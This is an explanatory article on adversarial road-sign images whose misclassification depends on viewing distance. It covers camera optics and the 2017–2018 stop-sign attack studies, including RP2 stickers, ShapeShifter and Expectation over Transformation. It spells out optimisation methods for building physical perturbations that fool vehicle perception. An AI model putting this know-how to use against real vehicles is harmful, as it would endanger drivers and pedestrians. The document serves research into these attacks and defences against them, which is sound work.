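# Adversarial images that change class with viewing distance, and what they could do to self-driving cars

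## What a camera records of a sign at different distances

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, usually while a person still reads it correctly. Most are designed to produce one wrong answer, but a distance-dependent adversarial image is designed to make a vision model assign it two chosen classes, one from far away and another from close up. This is possible because a distant camera records only the coarse part of a pattern, while a near one also records the fine part, so the model receives a different picture at each distance. Such images could affect self-driving cars because a car approaches every road sign from far to near within a few seconds and may act on what it reads.

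### Models and the search for a wrong answer

A classifier takes an image and returns a score for each class it knows, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". A standard function turns the scores into probabilities, and the most probable class is the answer. A detector also locates objects, returning a box for each with a class and a confidence, and discards boxes whose confidence is too low. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs for sign reading. A single-stage model finds and classifies signs in one pass. A two-stage system runs a detector that knows only the class "sign", then cuts out each box and passes it to a separate classifier. The two-stage design works better when there are many kinds of sign. A hiding attack, which stops a real sign from being detected, has to defeat the detector, while an attack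 that turns one sign into another may only need to defeat the classifier.

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to move each weight.

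An attacker can use the same machinery with the weights fixed and the image free to change. Write x for the image, P for the perturbation (the change added to it) and t for the class the attacker wants. The search looks for a P that makes the cross-entropy for t small while P stays within a set limit. It repeats one step many times:

P ← clip( P − a · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to P) )

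Here a is a small step size, and "clip" cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. An untargeted attack has no target class t and only lowers the model's score for the right class. Two research groups found this kind of search independently in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of such attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

Computing the gradient requires access to the model's inner workings, so an attack that uses it is called white-box. A black-box attacker lacks this access but can send the model many inputs and watch the outputs, or build the image on a substitute model and hope it works on the target too. Vassilev and colleagues also explain that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attack must succeed in several boxes of different scales at once. A printed pattern must also survive changes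 of distance, angle and light.

More than a decade of work has not removed the weakness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a standard research classifier that labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of images it still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks, was 0% when the attacker could shift each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. They attribute this to a mismatch in dimensions. Each small test image has 3,072 colour values, which make it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Natural photographs of one class fill only about 20 of those dimensions, but the images that the network confidently assigns to that class fill about 3,060. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so very close to any photograph of a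 dog there is an image that the network classifies as a cat. Training for robustness reduces the mismatch but does not eliminate it, even in the best of the 18 networks they compared.

### The size of a sign in pixels

How much of a pattern reaches the model depends first on how many pixels the sign covers. Treat the camera as a pinhole. Rays from the left and right edges of the sign cross at the pinhole and land on the sensor, which makes two similar triangles: the width of the picture is to the focal length as the width of the sign is to its distance. With the focal length f counted in pixels, and the sign's width w and distance Z in metres, the sign is

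n = f · w / Z

pixels wide. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the same relation for a sign's height. The focal length follows from the frame's width in pixels, N, and the horizontal field of view, α:

f = N / (2 · tan(α/2))

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) lists a frame 1,920 pixels wide and a view of 25.2 degrees to either side for the front camera in Waymo's public driving dataset. This gives a focal length of about 2,040 pixels, so 2,000 is a realistic round figure. At that focal length, a sign 0.75 m wide is 25 pixels across at 60 m and 150 pixels across at 10 m. A car at 50 km/h covers those 50 m in 3.6 seconds.

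With a longer lens, a sign covers the same number of pixels from farther away. Bar-Shalom, Philipp and Kishon (2025), in *On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection*, modelled a General Motors camera with a 24.9-degree field of view, which means a focal length of about 4,640 pixels. Their traffic signs were more than 96 pixels wide at distances under 31 m, and 23 pixels or fewer beyond 129 m. If only pixel count mattered, an image that changes class at 30 m for the camera with a 2,000-pixel focal length would change at about 70 m for the General Motors one.

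### The detail that fits into those pixels

Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across an image. One cycle is one full repeat, such as a dark stripe and the light stripe next to it. Any picture is a sum of stripe patterns of different frequencies and directions, with low frequencies forming the coarse shapes and high frequencies the fine detail. Recording a cycle takes at least two pixels, one for the dark half and one for the light, so a row of n pixels can record at most n/2 cycles.

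| Distance | Width of the sign | Most cycles across the sign | Finest cycle on the sign itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 25 pixels | 12.5 | 6 cm |
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 25 | 3 cm |
| 20 m | 75 pixels | 37.5 | 2 cm |
| 10 m | 150 pixels | 75 | 1 cm |

The camera can record detail between 12.5 and 75 cycles at 10 m but not at 60 m. A distance-dependent image has to use this band to change class, and most of the band becomes visible only late in the approach. Moving from 60 m to 30 m adds 12.5 cycles, while moving from 20 m to 10 m adds 37.5. The coarse shapes that produce the far class are still visible at 10 m, so the fine detail has to outweigh them.

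More pixels probably make that easier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* measured the smallest change that flips a classifier's answer at several image sizes.

This 2026 paper reports that, on one set of photographs, the average squared change per pixel fell by a factor of about 15 as image size rose from 64 to 400 pixels, and by a factor of about 26 when the attacker chose the target class. These were digital changes to whole images, whereas a camera must first record a printed sign.

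### Blur, false patterns and haze

Real cameras record less detail than the sampling limit allows. A lens spreads each point of light into a small blob, called the point spread function. Bar-Shalom and colleagues traced rays through a lens and windscreen and found that the blob's shape varies with distance and colour. Each sensor element then averages the light that falls on it. For square elements without gaps, this averaging alone leaves 64% of a pattern's contrast at the sampling limit. Blur also removes more detail from a distant sign than from a near one, because a blob two pixels wide spans 8% of the width of a 25-pixel sign but little more than 1% of the width of a 150-pixel sign.

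Cameras record colour in even less detail. Sensor elements measure only the amount of light, so manufacturers put a mosaic of colour filters over them. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) explain in *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, that the most common mosaic has one red, one blue and two green elements in each block of four, and that software fills in the missing values. Red samples are therefore two pixels apart, so the camera can record at most about 6 cycles of a purely red pattern across the sign at 60 m. Some car cameras replace some of the coloured elements with clear ones.

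Detail beyond the limit can appear in the image as a false, coarser pattern, an effect called aliasing. If a sign carries 20 cycles of stripes and the far camera has 25 pixels to record them, the image shows 5 cycles, the difference between the two numbers. The same effect causes the moiré in photographs of fine fabric. Pixel averaging cuts the contrast of the sign's stripes to about 23%, and many cameras have an anti-aliasing filter that blurs the light before it reaches the sensor. Any false pattern that remains reaches the model as a coarse shape that is not on the sign.

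Losing sharpness seems to have little effect on ordinary detection. *SS-SFR* (2024) blurred simulated driving scenes until their sharpness, measured as the frequency at which contrast drops to half, fell from 0.245 to about 0.119 cycles per pixel. The performance of three detectors of the time changed by less than 2%, apparently because they could find objects by coarse shape. Fine detail might still influence a detector when someone has designed it to mislead.

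Haze works differently. Air scatters light from the sign out of the line of sight and scatters skylight into it, so the recorded colour drifts towards that of the sky. Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, write this as an exponential decay:

recorded colour = sign colour · e^(−βZ) + sky colour · (1 − e^(−βZ))

The rate β depends on how hazy the air is. With β at 0.01 per metre, 55% of the contrast remains at 60 m and 90% at 10 m. Haze reduces the contrast of coarse and fine patterns by the same fraction, but fine detail already weakened by blur falls below the sensor's noise sooner.

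*The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested altered traffic signs printed on A4 paper. The attack success rate, the share of trials that produced the wrong result the attacker wanted, fell as the camera moved away. The study links this drop to poorer sampling of the small prints. A full-sized sign would cover the same number of pixels from farther away.

### Resizing before the model sees the image

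The model rarely receives the sensor's original pixels. Software in the camera system can crop and scale the frame, and scaling changes the focal length in pixels by the same factor. In *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026), one car camera has a focal length of 5,457 pixels at its full width of 2,880 pixels, and 2,425 after the frame shrinks to 1,280. In *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026), a 12-inch feature at 50 feet goes from 71 pixels to 30 when a 4,608-pixel frame shrinks to 1,920. According to the rover paper, this is a sampling estimate and does not guarantee recognition.

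Shrinking the frame in the worked example from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide leaves the sign about 8 pixels wide at 60 m and 50 at 10 m. At 10 m, the image can then hold at most 25 cycles across the sign instead of 75.

A two-stage system resizes again because its classifier takes crops of one fixed size. If that size is 64 pixels, software enlarges the 25-pixel crop from 60 m, which adds no detail, and shrinks the 150-pixel crop from 10 m, which limits it to 32 cycles across its width. Much of the detail that the camera recorded at 10 m never reaches the classifier, so an image designed from the camera's resolution alone could fail.

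### From a reading to a manoeuvre

*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in driving systems, divides the software into perception, localisation, prediction and planning. To perceive a road sign, the system first runs a detector on each camera frame. A tracker links detections across frames and continues to track an object for a short time when the detector misses it. In many cars these steps are part of traffic sign recognition (TSR), the function that finds and reads signs from camera images. The planner chooses an action, such as cruising or stopping, and the controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Some designs replace several of these stages with one network that turns images into driving decisions.

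An error early in the chain does not always affect braking. The tracker may fill in a missed detection, and Shen and colleagues point out that a miss at long range may not matter to automatic emergency braking. They therefore distinguish errors in a single model from system-level effects, which are changes in what the vehicle does, such as running a stop line.

The effect of a change also depends on how far the car is from the sign when it happens. A car at 50 km/h that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 32 m to stop. At that distance the example sign is 47 pixels wide, and most of its fine detail is not yet visible. If the sign first reads "stop" at 15 m, the car must brake hard, at 6.4 m/s², to stop in time.

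### Distance-dependent and distance-robust images

Most research on physical attacks has tried to defeat the effect of distance. A distance-robust adversarial image receives the same wrong class, or stays undetected, at every distance in a range. The usual method is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many simulated views, such as different sizes and angles. The patterns that Cheng and colleagues designed to hide pedestrians are of this kind, and their training simulates haze and camera blur. In symbols, with one target class t, the search minimises

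the average over all distances Z of loss( view of x + P from Z, t )

A distance-dependent image has a different target for each range:

loss( far view of x + P, t-far ) + loss( near view of x + P, t-near )

Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, also distinguish attacks that are invariant to a transformation of the image from attacks that depend on it, and show that a single perturbation can produce different chosen classes at different scales. Losing fine detail with distance makes it harder for an adversarial image to work the same way at every distance, but an image designed to change class can exploit that loss, because detail the camera doesn't record from far away can't affect the class it produces there.

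Neither description fits a pattern that merely stops working beyond a certain distance. A car approaching such a sign would still read it correctly from afar and incorrectly up close, but the attacker would have chosen only the incorrect reading.

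## The 2017 stop signs that worked only from some distances

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois studied how much of a threat adversarial stop signs pose to self-driving cars. Others had already shown that printed adversarial images could still fool a classifier when photographed from close by. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues objected that a moving car views a sign from many distances. They expected distance to spoil the attack, and mostly it did, but one of their attacks worked better from farther away. The models involved are long out of date, and the argument that followed was largely over by 2018. Several signs made during that argument turned out to depend on distance, although nobody was trying to make them do so.

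### Three attacks, two models and two distances

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They attacked YOLO, a single-stage detector trained on a general photograph collection in which "stop sign" is one of the classes. They also attacked a sign classifier that they had trained on German road signs and 150 of their own stop-sign pictures.

Their three attacks all follow the gradient of the loss. The fast sign method takes one large step, changing every colour value by 51 out of 255 in whichever direction raises the loss for the right class. The iterative method takes 20 smaller steps. The third uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation procedure, to look for a small change that produces a chosen wrong class:

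minimise c · |P| + loss( x + P, t )

The constant c sets the weight given to the size of the change. A detector has no single class score to attack, so against YOLO the researchers pushed the entire output towards zero, which makes the detector report nothing. They conceded that the attack was not ideal, because much of the optimization goes into changing outputs unrelated to stop signs.

The researchers altered images of 100 signs to fool YOLO and 30 to fool the classifier. They printed the clean and altered versions on A4 paper and photographed them with a webcam from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. A4 paper is 21 cm wide and a large American stop sign is 76 cm wide, so the prints looked about as big as real signs would at 1.8 m and 5.4 m. They ran YOLO on every photograph, including those of signs altered to fool the classifier, so that part of the experiment tests whether a pattern made for one model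 also fools another.

Their main measure is the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working once someone prints and photographs them:

destruction rate = (attacked signs that the model gets right again in the photograph) / (signs that the model gets right when clean and wrong when attacked)

A high rate means a weak physical attack. The detection rate, a simpler measure, is the share of all prints in which YOLO found a stop sign.

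| Target of the attack | Version of the sign | Detection rate at 0.5 m | Detection rate at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Clean | 67% | 30% | – | – |
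| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

As the researchers had expected, the destruction rate of the iterative attack on the detector rose with distance, from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. They attributed the rise to the fineness of the pattern, which the camera could no longer record from 1.5 m. The detection rates make the result look less dramatic. YOLO found about as many of the attacked prints at 1.5 m as at 0.5 m, 27% against 29%, while its detection of clean prints fell from 65% to 28%. The destruction rates correspond to 21 of 65 signs at 0.5 m and 24 of 28 at 1.5 m, so the 86% covers only the signs that YOLO could still find at that distance without any attack. Many of the originals were small crops of distant signs and were blurry when printed.

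The fast-sign attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked better from farther away. Its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, and at 1.5 m YOLO found only 7% of the attacked prints, against 30% of the clean ones. Lu and colleagues explained that the patterns made against the classifier were generally coarser and so easier to pick up from a distance. They also concluded that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and less well at others. A coarse pattern may do worse close up because the camera also records the sign's own edges and lettering sharply.

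This evidence is weak, because that half of the table covers only 30 signs, so 70% and 22% are 14 of 20 and 2 of 9, and the other two attacks on the classifier did not get stronger with distance. Still, it is what we would expect of a coarse pattern, given the optics.

### The drive-by test and the majority vote

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed larger signs, fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times in a Lincoln MKZ with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO, running in the car at two frames per second, detected a real sign from farther away than it detected the printed signs, including the clean ones. It rarely misclassified the attacked prints. In one run it labelled an attacked sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others. Lu and colleagues attributed the mistake to low resolution and ordinary detector error. At that frame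 rate, though, two frames cover about a second of driving, or 14 m at 50 km/h.

They inferred from this that the car would be safe, because a controller could take a rolling majority vote over the frames. Since attacks weaken with distance, the vote would start with many correct readings.

The number of frames a car reads correctly doesn't show whether the correct readings come early enough. Suppose a car at a steady 50 km/h reads a sign ten times a second from 60 m onwards. It gets the sign wrong until 32 m, where gentle braking would have to begin, and right from then on, which gives 20 wrong readings followed by 23 right ones. A running majority vote over the whole approach does not switch to "stop" until the car is about 3 m from the sign. A vote over only the last 11 frames switches at about 24 m, where the car can still stop by braking at 4.1 m/s².

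So a short rolling vote can correct the car's reading in this case, if the correct readings start early enough. Lu and colleagues assumed they would, because they expected attacks to fail from afar and work, if at all, close up. Their own fast-sign attack on the classifier showed the opposite pattern. A sign like that would produce wrong readings at the start of the vote and correct ones only in the last few metres.

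### Stickers that worked from 12 metres

OpenAI replied to the July paper with a picture of a cat that a classifier put in the same wrong class at many zoom levels. A second reply, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), used real stop signs and introduced a method called Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. RP2 is close to EOT but averages the loss over real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles as well as over simulated changes. A mask confines the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign, so the result can be a few black and white stickers that look like graffiti. The loss also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

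The researchers attacked two sign classifiers they had trained themselves, one on American signs and one on German signs with American stop signs added. They photographed each sign in the laboratory from 15 positions, between 1.5 m and 12 m away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The American classifier labelled a stop sign with abstract stickers "speed limit 45" from all 15 positions. The German one labelled a similar sign "speed limit 80" from 12 of them. The researchers then drove towards the signs from about 76 m away at up to 32 km/h, filming with a phone, and classified every tenth frame. The stickers succeeded in 84.8% of those frames against the American classifier and 87.5% against the German one. A clean sign produced no errors.

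In October 2017 the Illinois group objected in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a slower and more accurate two-stage detector, on the RP2 videos, and both detectors found the attacked signs about as well as the real ones. They argued that the RP2 results differed because those experiments cropped each frame closely around the sign and resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Near and far signs then fill the same 32 by 32 pixels, so the test removes nearly all the effect of distance that it was supposed to measure.

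The arithmetic supports them. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 76 cm sign is about 1,000 pixels wide at 1.5 m and 125 at 12 m, but the classifier receives it at 32 pixels in both cases. The laboratory distances therefore hardly tested loss of detail. On that camera, the sign would have to be about 48 m away before it was less than 32 pixels wide. The drive-by test began farther out, so it is better evidence of how loss of detail affects the attack.

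Lu and colleagues also argued that a real detector places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position and size within the box vary slightly each time, which might be enough to make the attack fail. Eykholt and colleagues later tested this by cropping images at random while keeping most of the sign in the picture. The cropping weakened the attack, but the stickers still produced the chosen class in 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. They produced some wrong class in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively.

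The October paper goes too far when it dismisses attacks on sign classifiers as of no interest in themselves because no application classifies closely cropped signs. Two-stage sign recognition does almost exactly that. Such a system resizes signs by design, which helps an attacker who wants the same wrong class at every distance. Lu and colleagues partly conceded this when they wrote that a detector's box may well reduce the effects of scale and angle. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, not that detectors were immune.

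### The detector attacks of 2017 and 2018

That claim held for about two months, and three of its four authors helped overturn it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for a pattern that lowers Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over frames from many videos of a camera approaching a sign. Small changes fooled the detector on a single image, but a printed sign needed changes so large that it barely passed as a stop sign.

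In Lu and colleagues' physical tests, the effect of distance was the reverse of what the July paper had led readers to expect. In front of trees, Faster R-CNN found one attacked sign in 2 of 17 far frames, 11 of 12 medium-range frames and 8 of 8 near frames. It found a clean sign in 16 of 17, 12 of 12 and 8 of 8. The most heavily altered pattern evaded detection more often. Over all three ranges, Faster R-CNN found a bright print of it in 1 of 35 frames and a dark print in 12 of 42, with 8 of those 12 at close range. Lu and colleagues admitted that poor contrast with the trees may have helped the attack. In front of the sky, the detector also missed most of the clean signs at long range, so those far frames are weak evidence about the attack. They concluded that it is hard to make a detector miss a nearby stop sign.

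Another test shrank the video frames to half size and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. Faster R-CNN detected the most heavily altered printed sign in 78 of 209 frames before this treatment and 72 of 209 after it. The pattern's effect evidently did not depend on detail that a distant camera would lose.

The RP2 group published its own detector attack in the same month, in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017). The evidence is a short video in which YOLO detects a stickered stop sign only when the camera is close to it. The group remarked that a car that detects a stop sign from a few feet away probably could not brake in time, a case the majority-vote argument does not cover.

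Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues reported fuller results in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They filmed attacked signs from 9 m away until the sign left the picture. YOLO missed a sign covered by a poster in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors, and a sign with two stickers in 85.0% indoors and 63.5% outdoors. On the same outdoor videos, Faster R-CNN, which the attacks were not designed to fool, missed the sign with the poster in 40.2% of frames and the one with stickers in 18.9%. Stickers on a wall or cupboard also made YOLO report stop signs that were not there, in 25% to 79% of frames depending on the video.

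Eykholt and colleagues accepted that a real car would probably act on a majority of predictions, and pointed out that their attack fooled YOLO in most frames. But their recording starts 9 m from the sign, and a car travelling at 50 km/h needs more than that to stop, even with hard braking. The recording can't show whether YOLO could have read the sign from 30 m and warned the car earlier. Their first patterns were pixelated and became less effective as the camera moved away. Adding a term to the loss that favours smooth patterns made the attack work from farther away, but it still failed when bad light, sharp angles or long range made the detail disappear.

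In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing a full drive up to a sign. They applied EOT to Faster R-CNN and attacked the classification in all of its candidate boxes at once. They changed only the red part of the sign, so that people could still read the lettering. In a car park, they set up a real stop sign next to an attacked one and drove towards the pair from about 60 m away, at 8 to 24 km/h. Faster R-CNN recognised the real sign in every frame. It recognised the attacked sign in 1 of 405 frames when the pattern was aimed at "person", in none of 445 when it was aimed at "sports ball", and in none of 367 when it had no target class. In more than half the frames of each video, it detected nothing where the attacked sign stood.

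Majority voting would not have helped against those signs, but the attack did not transfer well to other detectors. When Chen and colleagues ran seven others on their indoor photographs, six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures of the untargeted pattern.

### Signs that changed class by accident

These researchers all wanted one wrong result over the whole range. Their laboratory tables, read straight down the line of approach, contain signs that did something else. Eykholt and colleagues had tested a second set of stickers, made to look like graffiti, and Chen and colleagues had printed a stronger and a weaker version of their "sports ball" sign. With the camera directly in front, the top results were these:

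| Distance | Graffiti stickers, American sign classifier | Stronger "sports ball" sign, Faster R-CNN | Weaker "sports ball" sign, Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | speed limit 45 | sports ball | nothing |
| 9 m | speed limit 45 | sports ball | sports ball |
| 7.6 m | speed limit 45 | sports ball | sports ball |
| 6 m | speed limit 45 | sports ball | sports ball |
| 4.6 m | speed limit 45 | cake | stop sign |
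| 3 m | speed limit 45 | cake | stop sign |
| 1.5 m | stop | sports ball | cake |

The weaker sign gave the strangest results. As the camera got closer, the detector first found nothing, then labeled the sign a sports ball, then a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.94, and then a cake. Each result comes from a single photograph, and some of the top scores are low. At 1.5 m, for example, the graffiti sign scored only 0.40 for "stop", against 0.27 for "speed limit 45".

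The classifier received 32 by 32 pixels at every distance, so the finer detail recorded by the near camera also can't have directly caused the graffiti sign to switch class. Eykholt and colleagues suspected that some of the stickers did not line up with the planned regions. Faster R-CNN processes the whole photograph, so the extra detail is a more plausible cause for the two "sports ball" signs, though nobody tested this.

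### Which of the claims survived

The July paper was right that its patterns mostly stopped working when the distance changed, and that a test from one distance proves little about whether a car would be fooled. But those points didn't justify its reassurance about autonomous vehicles, and within a year attacks on detectors had removed the main support for it. The October paper's distinction between fooling a classifier and fooling a detector has held up better. Small changes could fool a detector on a single digital image, but the printed signs and stickers that fooled detectors in 2017 and 2018 all had patterns that people could easily see.

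Transfer between models looks more serious now than it did in 2018. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made RP2 patches against a classifier trained on the German signs and tested the patched images on four newer classifiers. These classifiers correctly labeled 96% to 99% of clean signs but 50% to 67% of patched ones. A new training method improved accuracy on the patched signs by at most about five points. Testing on several detectors has also become normal. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers six, up to YOLO v11, with real signs at a range of distances.

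An attack that fools one detector may not fool the whole perception system. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) compare a detector's boxes with the outlines a second model draws around each object, and treat disagreement as a sign of attack. A physical patch still made their detector miss traffic signs, but the comparison revealed the attack in real time.

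The early detector experiments share an important limitation for studying distance-dependent images. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, points out that a YOLO model trained on that general photograph collection can detect only one kind of road sign, the stop sign. The model could miss the sign or label it a cake, but it could not mistake it for a speed limit sign. None of these experiments let the model's output steer or brake a car, though researchers later tried this in simulation with the same attacks.

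## Keeping one wrong class at every zoom level

On 17 July 2017, OpenAI published *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), its reply to the Illinois group. It first shows how fragile an ordinary adversarial image is. Athalye altered a photograph of a tabby cat so that Inception v3, a classifier with 1,000 classes, labelled it "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. On the 299-pixel-wide images this classifier takes, that zoom moves the edges by about 0.3 pixels. For a camera 10 m from a sign, moving 2 cm closer enlarges the sign by the same factor.

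This supported the Illinois group, but Athalye then optimised a second image over many random zoom levels, and it kept its false label throughout. A third image kept its false label under random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes as well.

In a short paper from the same month, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) tried to make Inception v3 label a cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5 times. They compared three ways of searching for such an image, each of which could change a colour value by at most 5% of its full range, or about 13 steps out of 255. The ordinary search produced an image that worked only at its original size. The second search used five fixed sizes (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 times), and its image fooled the classifier at those sizes but not in between. The third drew new zoom levels at random at every step, and its image kept the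 false label over the whole range. They altered only pixels in a box around the cat and describe the change as imperceptible.

The second search's failure matters for road signs because a sign's image passes through every size as a car approaches. An attack that works at a handful of measured distances, like those in the 2017 laboratory tests, may still fail at distances in between. A fivefold zoom matches how much the sign's image grows as a car drives from 60 m to 12 m away, but it doesn't reproduce the optics, because enlarging a stored image adds no detail.

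### Expectation over Transformation step by step

The third search was the first version of EOT. It works like this:

1. Start with the unaltered image x and a perturbation P of zero.
2. Draw a few views at random from the chosen range, for example one at 1.7 times the original size and one at 4.2 times.
3. Render x + P in each view by resizing, rotating or darkening it as that view requires.
4. Run the classifier on each rendered picture and compute the loss towards the target class t.
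5. Average the losses, and trace the gradient of the average back through the classifier and the rendering to the pixels of P.
6. Move P a small step in the direction that lowers the average, clip it to the limit, and go back to step 2 with new views.

The objective is to choose the P that minimises

E over v ~ V of [ loss( v(x + P), t ) ], with every value of P between −ε and ε

V is the range of views together with the probability of each, and v is one view drawn from it. In that view, the classifier receives the picture v(x + P). E is the expected value, the average over all views weighted by their probabilities. The limit ε is the most that any colour value may change. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of t, minimising the expected loss is the same as maximising the expected log probability, which is how Athalye and Sutskever wrote the objective. The target t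 is the same in every view, whereas a distance-dependent image needs a target that changes with v.

The search can't compute an average over infinitely many views, so it estimates the gradient of that average from a few random views at each step. The estimate is right on average because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Five fixed views don't give such an estimate because they never sample the sizes in between.

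In October 2017 a longer paper appeared under the same title. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, measured the size of the change in the rendered views instead of on the original image. They also turned the hard limit into a penalty, so the search minimises

E over v ~ V of [ loss( v(x + P), t ) + λ · d( v(x + P), v(x) )² ]

Here d is the difference between the altered and unaltered pictures, measured in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people, and λ sets how much that difference counts. With this measure, fine detail adds to the penalty only in views sharp enough to show it.

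### Flat images and 3D-printed objects

For the October paper, Athalye and colleagues took 1,000 photographs, altered each one toward a random target class, and tested each altered image in 1,000 random views. Inception v3 classified the altered images as the target class in 96.4% of views on average, and in 80.1% of views for the least successful image. It classified them correctly in 0.9% of views, compared with 70.0% for the unaltered photographs.

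They then moved to solid objects. For each simulated view, a 3D renderer maps points on the object's surface pattern to pixels. The search treats this mapping as a fixed multiplication, so the gradient can pass back through it to the surface pattern. Across 100 simulated objects, the classifier chose the target class in 84.0% of views on average, but for at least one object it never did.

Finally, the researchers made two objects on a colour 3D printer, a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso". They photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints:

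| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Right class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised the unaltered prints every time. When it gave a wrong label other than the target, that label was often close to the target, such as "revolver" for the turtle and "coffee" for the baseball. Athalye and Sutskever had also printed their flat cat images and filmed them with a phone. They reported that the false label persisted as the scale and angle changed, but gave no success rate.

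These results made the turtle famous, but they are much better evidence about viewing angle than about distance. The final version of the longer paper lists the ranges the searches covered. The last column of the table converts each range of sizes into an approach that starts 60 m from a sign.

| Experiment | Sizes in the search | Rotations in the search | Equivalent approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat in the zoom test | 1 to 5 times | none | 60 m to 12 m |
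| 1,000 flat images | 0.9 to 1.4 times | up to 22.5° either way | 60 m to 39 m |
| Simulated and printed objects | camera distance 2.5 to 3.0 | any | 60 m to 50 m |

### What robustness costs

An image that has to work in more views generally needs a larger change. According to the final version of the paper, an image needs less change to work under rotations of up to 30° than under rotation, shifting and resizing together, and solid objects generally need more change than flat images. If the limit on the change is too tight or the range of views is too wide, the search finds nothing. No image can keep its wrong class under a "view" that replaces every pixel with a random value.

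In Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary attack takes 100 steps with one view each and can change each colour value by up to 2 out of 255. An attack that resists rotations of up to 45° either way takes 300 steps with ten views each and can change each value by up to 8. The second attack runs the classifier 3,000 times instead of 100, but even that is too little computing to deter an attacker. Athalye chose these settings for a tutorial, so they don't show the least that would have worked.

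The change gets much bigger when one pattern must also work in any scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) extended the average to random photographs and random positions, and did not try to hide the pattern. Its printed sticker, placed beside a banana, changed a classifier's answer from "banana" at 97% confidence to "toaster" at 99%. The patch also had some effect on a phone app it wasn't designed for, but only when it took up a large part of the picture. A sign at 60 m fills a twenty-fifth of the area it fills at 12 m, so a patch on it takes up the smallest part of the picture at the start of the approach, unless a detector crops the sign out first.

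EOT also depends on how well the simulated views match the real ones. Athalye and colleagues called theirs a crude approximation and noted that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. This still matters in practice because EOT remains a standard method and the ranges are often narrow. In *The Outline of Deception*, the search for altered traffic signs covered scale factors from 0.9 to 1.1, equivalent to an approach from 60 m to only 49 m. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests patches in driving scenes, draws eight views per step and simulates some loss of camera resolution. Its scale factors run from 0.7 to 1.25, equivalent to an approach from 60 m to 34 m.

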